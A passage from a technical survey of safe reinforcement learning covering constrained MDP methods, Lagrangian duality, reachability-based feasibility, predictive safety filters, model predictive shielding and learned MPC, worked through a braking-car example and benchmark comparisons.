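The implemented algorithm departs further from the theorem because it uses linear approximations of the objective and the cost constraint and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, all estimated from a limited number of runs. It then shortens the proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the conditions. If a bad step leads to a policy from which no update inside the trust region can bring the cost back within budget, CPO uses the next update only to reduce the cost, regardless of reward.

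Because of these errors, Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin in most of their tests. They gave the agent an extra penalty for states from which a learned model predicted that it would soon become unsafe. With this margin, CPO almost never exceeded the true limit, and even without it the excess was small. CPO stayed near the limit more consistently than the Lagrangian method did, without giving up reward. These results made it a standard point of comparison, and most of the newer methods below try to match its steadiness with less computation.

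### Whether the right price leads to the right policy

The Lagrangian may not be equivalent to the original problem for any value of the multiplier. Suppose an agent has a fast policy with reward 10 and cost 1 and a slow policy with reward 6 and cost 0, and its average cost must not exceed 0.25. The best choice is to use the fast policy on a quarter of runs and the slow policy on the rest, which gives an average cost of 0.25 and an average reward of 0.25·10 + 0.75·6 = 7.

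The table shows the reward minus λ times the cost for three values of the multiplier λ. The last row adds the budget term λB to the highest value in each column, which gives the maximum of the Lagrangian for that λ.

| | λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Slow | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fast on a quarter of runs | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Largest value of the Lagrangian | 8.5 | 7 | 7.5 |

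For every λ ≥ 0, the maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is at least 7, the best reward within the budget, and at λ = 4 it equals 7. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the smallest of these maxima equals the best constrained reward in any CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, provided at least one policy costs strictly less than the budget (Slater's condition).

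The result is surprising because expected reward is a non-convex function of the policy, and such problems usually have a gap. The proof represents each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. Expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and for any mixture of two policies' frequencies, there is a policy that produces it. The pairs of cost and reward that an agent can achieve therefore form a convex set, and a straight line of the right slope touches this set where the cost equals the budget. In the example, the line runs from the slow policy to the fast one, and its slope of 4 units of reward per unit of cost is the best multiplier.

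A neural network can represent only some policies, but Paternain and colleagues show that this matters little if the network is flexible enough. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, its visiting frequencies differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound is 100ε when γ is 0.99, so tasks with long horizons need a closer match.

The theorem concerns the best value, but an agent needs a policy. At λ = 4, all three policies in the table have a Lagrangian of 6, so an algorithm that maximises the Lagrangian may return the fast policy, which exceeds the budget fourfold, or the slow one, which earns one unit less reward than the mixture. No value of λ makes the mixture the only maximiser, because the fast policy alone is best when λ is slightly lower and the slow policy alone is best when it is slightly higher.

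Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this problem is general, because the best constrained policies always maximise the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third place between them. At the best multipliers, every policy scores the same, including one that never leaves the first region. They expect such ties to be widespread because constrained problems often need a random mixture, whereas an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic best policy.

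### Letting the price vary while the agent acts

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues fix this by adding the multiplier λ to the state. During training, the policy receives λ as an extra input and learns what to do for every value of it. In operation, the agent keeps updating λ using the costs it incurs, so λ keeps changing and the policy changes with it.

In the two-policy example, let η be 0.4 and let the agent update λ after each run. A fast run raises λ by 0.4·(1 − 0.25) = 0.3, and a slow run lowers it by 0.1. Starting with λ at 3.95, the agent drives fast and λ rises to 4.25. It then drives slowly three times, λ falls to 4.15, 4.05 and 3.95, and the cycle repeats. One run in four is fast, so the average cost is 0.25 and the average reward is 7. The sequence does as well as the best policy would, although no individual run follows that policy.

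The multiplier keeps a running record of how far the agent has violated the constraints. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average satisfies the constraints with probability one, and that the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. They also tested the method on an agent that had to divide its time between four regions, with minimum shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four minimums.

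The guarantee does not apply to any particular run. If the agent starts with λ = 0, as in their algorithm, its first fourteen runs are all fast and put it 10.5 units of cost over budget. Later runs offset only a small part of this, so the total stays about ten units too high. The average falls back towards the budget only because this excess is spread over more and more runs. That may be acceptable for energy use, but it is a poor way to limit collisions.

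A designer can also break the tie by saving the policies from many stages of training and picking one at random for each run, although storing them all is impractical for large networks. Another option is the augmented Lagrangian, which subtracts a further (ρ/2)·(C(π) − B)² for some positive ρ. With ρ = 2 and λ = 4, the fast policy now has a value of 6.44 and the slow one 6.94, while the mixture stays at 7, the highest value. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this kind of method to make the last policy in training converge, so there is no need to average over earlier ones.

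Random mixtures are undesirable in a safety-critical machine. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent can do without them if its states vary continuously and neither the starting state nor the next state has a positive probability of taking any exact value. The environment then supplies the randomness. For example, a driver who reads the wind speed before each trip can drive fast on about a quarter of trips by doing so only when the wind speed is below its 25th percentile. Rozada and colleagues show that the theorem of Paternain and colleagues still holds for such policies. They also add small quadratic terms for the actions and the multiplier, which make the last policy converge to a near-optimal one under some further assumptions.

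### Current methods and their scores

Oscillation around the limit is still the main practical complaint about the Lagrangian method. One remedy uses a PID controller, borrowed from engineering, to adjust the multiplier according to the accumulated excess cost, the present excess and its rate of change. *CSPO* (2026) compares a new algorithm with several existing ones, including this PID method, on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robots. In five tasks the robot has to run forward without going too fast, and in the other four it has to reach goals without entering unsafe regions. The comparison covers how quickly a policy returns to the limit after exceeding it, as well as its final score.

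Hazra and colleagues observe that many penalty methods act only once the agent exceeds the cost limit. Their method, IP3O, gives the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit. The bonus levels off at a value α, so the agent gains almost nothing from being far more cautious than necessary. It turns smoothly into a penalty above the limit. They compared IP3O with eight other safe learning methods, including CPO, on three sets of simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25.

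On two of the running robots, two older methods earned more reward than IP3O but never settled on a policy within the limit. On a third set of tasks, most methods did not consistently stay within the limit. IP3O had the lowest violations overall on two of the three sets. On the navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, where Hazra and colleagues set α to only 0.1, it also often exceeded the limit, in exchange for much higher rewards. The policy's safety therefore depends on α, which the designer tunes by experiment.

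Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, attribute part of the instability to the form of the policy. Most methods draw actions from a single bell curve. If an obstacle can be passed on the left or the right, the curve may be centered on an action that leads straight into it. Their method, ALGD, uses a diffusion model, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps, so it can represent both ways around. ALGD also uses an augmented Lagrangian and several networks that estimate the cost independently.

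ALGD met the cost limit on every task tested, with competitive rewards. Several ordinary Lagrangian methods earned high rewards on the harder navigation tasks and on a running robot, but went well over the limit. Adding the augmented Lagrangian to a Gaussian policy did not consistently improve results, so the gain seems to require both changes.

Training and testing these methods takes a lot of simulated experience. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) and the benchmark *CRAX* (2026) both address this need.

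Policy learning has become steadier since CPO, but a method can meet the cost limit on every task and still break a hard constraint on every run. A navigation run in Safety Gymnasium lasts 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per run.

### What an expected-cost guarantee permits

Suppose a delivery robot crashes on 1 run in 100, and each crash costs 1. Its expected cost per run is 0.01. If the budget is also 0.01, the policy satisfies the constraint, and the algorithm is not required to change it. A fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day would crash about 100 times a day.

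A smaller budget would allow fewer crashes, but rare crashes are hard to learn from. A batch of 100 training runs under this policy contains no crashes 37% of the time, and the multiplier then falls as though the robot were safe. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a crash.

A budget of zero would express the hard constraint exactly, but Slater's condition would fail, because costs are never negative and no policy can cost strictly less than zero. The duality theorem would then no longer apply, although its conclusion may still hold in particular cases. The multiplier could also never decrease, because each update adds η·C(π), which is never negative. As long as random exploration causes an occasional violation, the multiplier keeps rising until the reward hardly affects the policy.

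### Learning which states are safe

Researchers who want a policy to respect a hard constraint have therefore trained the network to learn a feasibility function F instead of an average cost. The safe states, from which the agent can stay within the limits from then on, are those with F(s) ≤ 0.

Yang and colleagues describe several such functions. One is the familiar expected cost with a charge of 1 for each violation, required to be exactly zero. Another is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation, so that the value is 1 if the agent is over the limit now and 0 if it never will be. A third, the reachability value, records the worst moment of the whole future:

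F(s) = maxₜ h(sₜ).

The braking car, with h = −d, needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. If it starts braking 20 m from the wall, it is closest to the wall when it stops 10 m away, so F is −10. If it starts at 9 m, a model that lets the car pass through the wall would have it stop 1 m beyond, so F is +1. The reachability value is thus the safety margin from the first section with its sign reversed. It also changes gradually as the danger grows, whereas a cost of 0 or 1 stays at 0 until impact.

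An agent can learn F without a model because the value at one state depends on the value at the next:

F(s) = max{ h(s), F(s′) }.

The worst moment from now on is either the present one or the worst moment after the next step. Each recorded step provides h(s) and the next state s′, and training adjusts the network until its estimate at s matches the larger of h(s) and its estimate at s′. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates future reward in the same way, but with a sum instead of a maximum.

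In practice the equation needs a discount factor to make the repeated updates converge:

F(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{ h(s), F(s′) }.

Discounting makes some unsafe states count as safe, because it mixes in the present state, which may still satisfy the constraint. For the car at 10 m/s with time steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, the discounted value under full braking reaches zero at 9.3 m from the wall instead of 10 m. A car 9.5 m away would count as safe, although it can't stop in time. With γ = 0.999, the error shrinks to 7 cm.

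Once F is available, Yang and colleagues' method updates the policy to maximise reward in states that F classifies as safe. In all other states, the update ignores reward and reduces F, which means getting out of danger or at least making the violation smaller. The method therefore needs no weight for trading reward against safety. If F is exact, the set of safe states grows with every iteration until it is as large as possible.

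### Constraints in the plan and constraints in the world

A policy that satisfies its constraints in training may still break them in operation. Yang and colleagues help explain why by distinguishing the constraints in the world, which must hold at every step forever, from the constraints in the plan, which the designer chooses so that a computer can handle them. For MPC, the plan is the problem that the solver works on at each step, and for a learned policy it is the training problem.

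A policy is initially feasible in a state if it satisfies the plan's constraints from there. It is endlessly feasible if it also satisfies them from every state it later visits. Only endless feasibility keeps the agent safe. With a one-second check, the policy of the car 9 m from the wall is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible.

In MPC, the two usually differ because the constraint is badly chosen, such as a short horizon without a terminal set. A learned policy can also fail because its training is incomplete. Using the reachability value as the constraint solves the first problem. If the plan only requires F(s′) ≤ 0 for the next state, and F is the exact value for the safest policy, then looking one step ahead is enough and the agent can use every state from which safety is possible. Incomplete training remains a problem even then.

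Yang and colleagues tracked how the policy's safety changed during training in the braking task, using two small networks, one for the policy and one for the expected reward. After 10 training iterations with a ten-step constraint, the policy was safe only from a small set of states, and cars that started at high speed crashed even where they could have braked in time. From some states outside this set, the policy met the constraint for ten steps and crashed later. The safe set grew steadily, and after 10,000 iterations it was close to that of an MPC controller with the same constraint.

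With the reachability constraint, the two sets differed most at the start of training, because the constraint allows any next state from which recovery is still possible, and an untrained policy may fail to recover. A control barrier function, which also limits how fast the margin may shrink, kept the two sets almost equal throughout training, but the policy braked earlier than necessary. A learned policy's safe set can change during training, while a planner's stays fixed, which is a strong reason to train the policy in simulation when the limit must never be broken.

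The theory assumes that the present state and action fully determine the next state, so it does not cover the gusts and slips that made expected performance attractive. It also requires the exact F, which a neural network only approximates. If the network is wrong about a few states near the boundary, the set it classifies as safe is no longer invariant, and a policy that relies on it can leave the truly safe states without warning. Yang and colleagues note that formally verifying the network could restore a guarantee, but that such methods again become impractical as systems grow.

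Errors on the side of caution reduce reward. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the reachability method of Yu and colleagues had low costs and low rewards. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a learned safe set that was smaller than the true one, which kept the agent away from states it could have used safely.

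## The case for a learned policy checked by a safety filter

The methods at the end of the previous section train a policy together with an estimate of the safe states, so one training error can reduce both reward and safety. A safety filter separates the two tasks. Any ordinary reinforcement learning method can train the policy, and the filter changes a proposed action only if the agent might be unable to stay within the limits after taking it.

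The main argument for separating the policy from the filter is that keeping an agent safe is usually easier than making it perform well. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, compare the filter to a driver assistance system that can overrule a student driver. The system has to prevent accidents but doesn't have to drive comfortably or quickly. A designer can also retrain the policy for a new goal and keep the filter, as long as the machine and its limits don't change.

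### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter is a small change to MPC. It keeps the conditions of the planning problem, including the terminal set, and also confines the plan to states and actions for which the model is reliable. Only the objective is new. If the policy proposes the action p, the solver looks for the feasible plan whose first action a₀ minimises

‖a₀ − p‖.

If some feasible plan starts with p, the minimum is zero and the agent carries out the proposal. Otherwise, it takes the action closest to p that can start a feasible plan. The later actions don't appear in the objective. They form a backup plan, whose only purpose is to show that the agent can still reach the terminal set.

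In the earlier braking example, the car is 10.5 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. The horizon is ten steps of 0.1 seconds, and the terminal condition is v²/10 ≤ d.

1. The policy proposes coasting, so p = 0.
2. Coasting for one step would leave the car 9.5 m from the wall at a speed that needs 10 m to stop, so no feasible plan starts that way. The solver finds that the gentlest possible first action is braking at 2.47 m/s². The backup plan continues with nine steps of full braking and ends at 5.25 m/s and 2.76 m from the wall, exactly the distance the car would then need.
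3. The car brakes at 2.47 m/s² for 0.1 seconds.
4. The policy makes a new proposal from the new state (9.51 m and 9.75 m/s). The car has no margin left, so the filter will turn any proposal into full braking.

The MPC controller in the earlier example began to brake gently at 15 m because its objective penalised hard braking. The filter's objective has no such penalty, so it would let the car coast from 15 m to 10 m from the wall and then brake fully. A filter that interferes as little as possible therefore intervenes late and forcefully, and the policy has to provide a smooth stop.

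### When the filter finds no new plan

If the terminal set is invariant and the model is exact, the shifted-plan proof from MPC applies, so the filter's problem stays solvable. Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that a known terminal controller can keep the agent within the limits forever from any state in the terminal set, even if the agent leaves the set. Such sets are easier to find, but the filter's problem can then become infeasible even though the agent is safe. Their algorithm handles this infeasibility in three stages.

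1. At every step, it tries to solve the problem with the full horizon n. If that works, the agent takes the first action of the plan.
2. If it fails, the algorithm solves the problem again with a horizon of n − 1 steps, then n − 2 at the next step, and so on. The unused part of the last full plan always satisfies this shorter problem.
3. If the horizon shrinks to zero, the agent has arrived in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over.

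The shorter problems still minimise the change to the proposed action, so the policy keeps some influence while the agent follows its way out.

Suppose the car's engineers have checked emergency braking only at speeds up to 5 m/s and from at least 2.5 m away, and use those states as the terminal set. At 10 m/s and 10.3 m from the wall, the only feasible plan is ten steps of full braking, which ends at 5 m/s and 2.8 m. One step later, any ten-step plan would end at most 2.33 m from the wall, outside the terminal set, so the full problem has no solution. The nine-step problem still has one, as does the eight-step problem at the next step, and so on. The full problem never becomes solvable again, but after ten steps the terminal controller takes over and safely brakes the car to a standstill 0.3 m from the wall.

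To allow for an inexact model, the complete version of the filter tightens the limits, much as tube MPC does, and keeps the predicted model error along the plan below a bound. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any amount of tightening there is a small enough error bound for the agent to stay within the limits at all times with a chosen probability, provided that the first problem has a solution. (Where such bounds come from when the model is a neural network is a separate matter.)

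They tested this version on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The terminal set contained states near the bottom, where the terminal controller could let the pendulum hang. The algorithm began with a little data from around that position and updated its model after every attempt. After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of experience, the pendulum reached the top without having broken a limit. The filter intervened less as the model improved. The same learning policy broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

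### Filters that compute more in advance

Other filters divide the computation differently. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by how they represent the safe states.

| Filter | Computed in advance | Computed at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | the safety margin of every state on a grid | a look-up of the stored margin |
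| Control barrier function | a function b that is at least zero only in a safe set | the closest action that meets one condition on the next state |
| Predictive safety filter | a small terminal set and its controller | a backup plan over the whole horizon |
| Model predictive shielding | a backup policy and the resting states it can reach | a simulation of the backup policy |

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works backwards from the states that break a limit and approximates the largest safe set. Like any grid method, it needs computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For the car, the stored value would be the margin d − v²/10. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) points out that a controller derived from such a function never lets the margin fall. The car would brake fully even 100 m from the wall, so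 engineers usually switch the filter on only near the boundary of the safe set.

A control barrier function lets the margin fall, but only gradually. In a simple version, the next state must satisfy

b(s′) ≥ (1 − α)·b(s),

where α lies between 0 and 1. If b is the car's margin and α is 0.1, the margin may shrink by at most 10% per step. At 15 m and 10 m/s the margin is 5 m, and one step of coasting would use up a fifth of it, so this filter brakes at 2.47 m/s². At that speed it starts to intervene just under 20 m from the wall. The car slows down earlier and more smoothly than under the predictive filter, but the barrier filter overrides many proposals that are safe.

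Finding b is the hard part. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that designers obtain it from expert knowledge or from optimisation methods that scale better than reachability, and that the resulting safe set may be smaller than the largest possible one. A stored set is also hard to update when the limits change during operation. A predictive filter can include a new limit in the next problem it solves, although its guarantee then needs the same care as MPC's.

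Model predictive shielding avoids both the stored set and the optimisation. It simulates the proposed action followed by a fixed backup policy, such as "brake to a halt". If the simulated agent comes to rest safely, the real agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy.

### Recovering without stopping

A fixed backup policy is simple to check, but it can keep an agent from reaching its goal. If a robot's policy proposes an action that could lead to a collision, the shield makes it stop, even when it could have steered around the obstacle. The robot then tries the same approach and has to stop again. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting loss "recovery regret". It is the expected difference between the best total reward available from the states where the shield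 intervenes and the reward still available after the backup action.

Their method, Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding (DMPS), still uses the backup policy to decide whether a proposal is safe. If it isn't, a planner searches for the n-step sequence that maximises

Σₖ γᵏ r(sₖ, aₖ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ), with k running from 0 to n − 1,

where every state along the way must be one from which the backup policy could still bring the agent to rest. Q is the learned estimate of the reward after the plan ends. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, or the ordinary backup action if the planner finds nothing. After each intervention, the training data receive two records. One gives the rejected proposal a large penalty, and the other shows what the planner's action earned, so the policy can learn to recover without help.

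Banerjee and colleagues compared DMPS with ordinary shielding on 13 simulated tasks, using a planning horizon of five steps. On the five tasks with fixed surroundings, neither shield intervened after training. On the eight with moving obstacles, the DMPS shield intervened about 21 times per run on average, compared with about 90 for the ordinary shield.

The difference was greatest in a task where the goal lay behind two rotating circular walls, each with a narrow opening. For an agent that could accelerate in any direction, the ordinary shield intervened 240 times per run and the average return was −0.9, compared with 24 interventions and a return of 13.0 under DMPS. Under the ordinary shield, the agent kept backing away from the first opening, so it rarely gained experience beyond that point and most of its policies never learned to get through. DMPS helped less when a two-wheeled robot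 had to avoid moving obstacles, where interventions fell only from 145 to 105 and the return rose from 6.3 to 7.4. Three learning methods without a shield, including CPO, had negative returns on all eight moving tasks because their policies learned from the collision penalties to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, as the planner's search becomes exhaustive, the recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the planning horizon. But with γ = 0.99, a five-step horizon reduces the bound by only 5%, so the good results probably depend a lot on the learned estimate Q. DMPS also needs an exact, deterministic model, and its planner averaged 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened, or four of the braking car's time steps.

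### How a filter can interfere with the policy

The standard objection to filters is that the policy and the filter work against each other. Suppose a drone's policy keeps steering towards a point outside the permitted area. The filter turns the drone back at the boundary, the policy steers it outwards again, and the drone swings back and forth. Engineers call this chattering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, warn that it can also be unsafe, because rapid changes of input may cause more model error than the filter allows for.

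Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trace the problem to the filter's objective, which counts only the correction to the present action. Their alternative predicts what the policy will propose over the next M steps and minimises the sum of the corrections, so the filter begins to turn the drone earlier. The constraints and the proof of recursive feasibility stay the same. On a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, setting M to 10 reduced the average swing near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. As far as the researchers knew, only one earlier paper had tested a predictive safety filter on real robots, which were miniature racing cars.

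The filter can also hide information during training. When the car is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the only safe action is braking at 5 m/s². Whether the policy proposes braking at 0 or 4.9 m/s², the filter changes the action to 5 m/s². Both proposals therefore earn the same reward, and the data do not show that 4.9 was nearly right. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. Many algorithms improve the policy by following the slope of a learned value function. If that function is accurate, it is flat in the direction of the filter's correction, so its slope does not move the policy towards the safe actions.

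A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, or make it the last layer of the policy and calculate how the corrected action changes with the proposed one. In the second option, a small change to the proposal in the direction of the correction has no effect on the corrected action. In tests with deterministic policies, Markgraf and colleagues found that treating the filter as part of the environment worked better on three of four tasks, and some training runs with the built-in filter never converged. For a common class of algorithms with random policies, the two options produce identical updates.

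The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the square of the correction, so that 4.9 becomes a better proposal than 0. With such penalties, or similar terms in the training objective, the built-in filter matched or beat the other option for deterministic policies, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. On the pendulum task, large penalties sometimes made the policy much worse.

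In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) measured how much it helps to train the policy with the filter in place. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the permitted area, so it could not achieve a perfect score of 250 without leaving that area. In the filtered training runs, they penalised the policy when the filter corrected it and started the drone only from states that the filter could certify as safe.

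| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps over a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

Adding a filter to a finished policy lowered its score by 22 points, and training with the filter recovered 14 of them. The advantage over the best unfiltered training was small compared with the variation between runs. The clearer benefits were smoother flight and far fewer violations during training. The remaining 0.22% occurred because the filter used soft constraints. No finished policy broke a limit with the filter on, but all of them did with it off, and without it a policy trained with a small correction penalty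 could hardly fly the course. On the real drone, training with the filter raised the score from 264 to 316, although a policy trained with only a penalty for violations reached 312.

### Why a perfect filter need not cost reward

These results show that training can recover much of the performance lost to a filter, but they don't show whether it could recover all of it. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares that reward with the best reward of any policy that never breaks a limit.

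Let C be the largest controlled invariant set within the limits. An action is safe in a state s of C if every next state that can follow it is also in C. A perfect filter φ turns a proposal p into an action φ(s, p) with two properties:

- φ(s, p) is always safe,
- if p is already safe, φ(s, p) = p.

The filtered decision process is the original task with this filter built into the environment. The agent may propose any action, but the next state and the reward depend on φ(s, p). If every run starts in C and rewards are bounded, three claims hold.

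1. The agent never leaves C, whatever policies the algorithm tries during training.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on the filtered one.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible value in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter comes within ε of the best policy that never breaks a limit.

The first claim follows from the first property of the filter, one step at a time. The second holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary Markov decision process with fixed rules, though the algorithm must still explore enough of it. For the third, consider the best value V(s) that the agent can achieve from s in the filtered process. It satisfies

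V(s) = max over all proposals p of { r(s, φ(s, p)) + γ·E[V(s′)] }.

The best value for an agent that may choose only safe actions satisfies

V(s) = max over all safe actions a of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] }.

By the first property, the filter produces only actions in the set over which the second maximum is taken. By the second property, it can produce every action in that set, since the agent can obtain any of them by proposing it. The two equations are therefore the same, and because γ is less than 1, they have only one bounded solution.

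For the car at 10.5 m, the safe actions run from 2.47 to 5 m/s². The theorem would hold even if the filter changed every unsafe proposal to full braking, because the agent could still apply 2.47 m/s² by proposing it. Long-run performance depends on the filter leaving safe actions unchanged, not on the size of its corrections. Penalizing corrections doesn't lower the best achievable value either, since an optimal policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the safe action itself. A policy that explores at random can't avoid every correction, which may be why the heaviest penalty in the drone experiment reduced the score.

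This theorem is a good answer to the claim that filters inevitably limit performance. If chattering lowers reward, the best policy in the filtered process avoids it. But the theorem doesn't cover a policy trained without the filter, and it concerns the result of training rather than its speed. Action aliasing can still slow an algorithm down or stop it short of the optimum, and Oh and colleagues leave the rate of convergence to future work.

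### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled robot in a walled square. In one task it had to reach a goal without touching four pillars, and in the other it had to circle as fast as possible without crossing the walls. They first trained a fallback policy to avoid danger and a network to estimate the safety margin. One filter relied on this network. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the robot almost came to rest without breaking a limit.

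They trained the policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, and compared them with CPO and with unfiltered SAC, whose runs ended at the first violation. Training lasted 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task, with five random seeds for each method.

The simulation-based filter allowed no violations in any of the ten training runs. The network-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Policies trained with either filter ended with returns at least as high as those of unfiltered SAC. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter led to the highest return and the fastest learning, probably because going faster often sends an untrained robot into the wall and the filter prevents those failures. CPO was still well behind when the training budget ran out. With more training, it caught up on the goal task, but on the circle task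 it stayed below the policy trained with the simulation-based filter.

The count of zero violations covers only the training after the fallback policy was learned. Learning that policy took 2 million steps, 20 times the budget of the goal task. The simulation-based filter can predict the robot's movements exactly only because the robot is itself simulated. For the network-based filter, Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds and reported the one with the best combination of return and violations.

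Neither filter is the perfect one in the theorem. The simulation-based filter rejects any proposal from which its fallback policy can't recover, even if a better fallback could. Its high returns show that a filter can be more restrictive than the ideal without reducing performance. But the two tasks may make this easy, since the circle lies inside the walls and the shortest path to the goal often avoids the pillars.

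### When the filter is only approximate

A perfect filter requires the largest controlled invariant set, which designers can't compute for most machines. Oh and colleagues put the grid method's limit at six state variables, while the robot in their tests has 40 or 72 sensor readings, depending on the task. Real filters therefore make two kinds of error, with different consequences.

Suppose the car's filter is designed for brakes that deliver 4 m/s² when they really deliver 5. It requires v²/8 ≤ d, so at 10 m/s it keeps the car at least 12.5 m from the wall instead of 10 m. The car stays safe and training still converges, but only to the best policy within the smaller safe set. The policy loses no performance if the task never requires those last 2.5 m, but it can lose a lot if the goal lies there.

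If the filter assumes 6 m/s² instead, it accepts a speed of 10 m/s at 8.33 m from the wall, and the car hits the wall at 4.1 m/s even under full braking. The theorem's first claim then fails. The third also fails, because the policy may earn its reward in states that no safe policy would enter. Training can make this error more dangerous. Where speed or a short path earns reward, the algorithm pushes the policy towards the edge of what the filter allows, so the agent will visit the wrongly accepted states more often than it would by chance.

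Like any hard constraint, the theorem's requirement also needs a known bound on disturbances. Without one, there may be no action that keeps every possible next state in C.

The filter must also be a fixed function of the current state. Wabersich and Zeilinger's fallback depends on the number of steps since the full problem last had a solution, but a designer could add that number to the state. The multi-step filter that reduced chattering is harder to reconcile with this requirement. It uses the policy's predicted actions, so it changes as the policy learns, and it may alter a safe action now to avoid a larger correction later.

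The real drone experiment shows how the choice of an error bound can weaken the filter's guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew the drone in a laboratory where a motion capture system measured its position, so the filter had unusually good information about the state. The largest model error they measured was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the filter's bound at the mean error plus three standard deviations, which was 0.052. The guarantee therefore didn't cover the largest errors they had seen.

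## The case for training the planner itself

A predictive safety filter solves a planning problem at every step, but only to check the action another policy proposes. Some researchers prefer to choose actions with the solver itself and use learning to improve the problem it solves. The designer specifies a cost function, a model and constraints, as in ordinary MPC. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts these based on how well the agent performs on the real system.

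### A planner with adjustable parts

Let θ be the list of numbers that learning may change. The planning problem becomes

minimise Σₖ γᵏ ℓ_θ(sₖ, aₖ) + γⁿ F_θ(sₙ), with k running from 0 to n − 1,

subject to sₖ₊₁ = f_θ(sₖ, aₖ), h_θ(sₖ, aₖ) ≤ 0 and sₙ in T_θ.

Each choice of θ defines a policy, and the learning algorithm treats θ as it would treat the weights of a neural network. Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies*, argue that this structure has advantages over a network. A designer can start from known physics, learn one component while fixing the others, and keep the limits as constraints. (In another combination that Reiter and colleagues describe, MPC serves as an expert for training a network, which then runs without a solver.)

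Fitting the model more closely to the data does not always lead to better actions, even though the model is the obvious component to learn. A simplified model is bound to be wrong somewhere, and the fitting procedure does not account for which errors matter for the task. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked whether adjusting the planner's other parts could compensate for a wrong model.

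### How a wrong model can lead to the right action

Their central theorem says that it can. Let V(s) be the lowest expected total cost that the agent can achieve from s in the real world, and let Q(s, a) be the lowest it can achieve if it takes action a first. Let f̂ be the wrong model. The planner uses V as its terminal cost and replaces the stage cost ℓ by

ℓ̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(f̂(s, a)).

Because Q(s, a) = ℓ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], this is the same as

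ℓ̂(s, a) = ℓ(s, a) + γ·(E[V(s′)] − V(f̂(s, a))).

The modified cost is thus the true cost plus a term that corrects for the model's prediction errors. If an action leads to worse states than the model predicts, this term is positive and makes up the difference.

In the total cost of a plan, most of the V terms cancel, which leaves

Q(s₀, a₀) + Σₖ γᵏ (Q(sₖ, aₖ) − V(sₖ)), with k running from 1 to n − 1.

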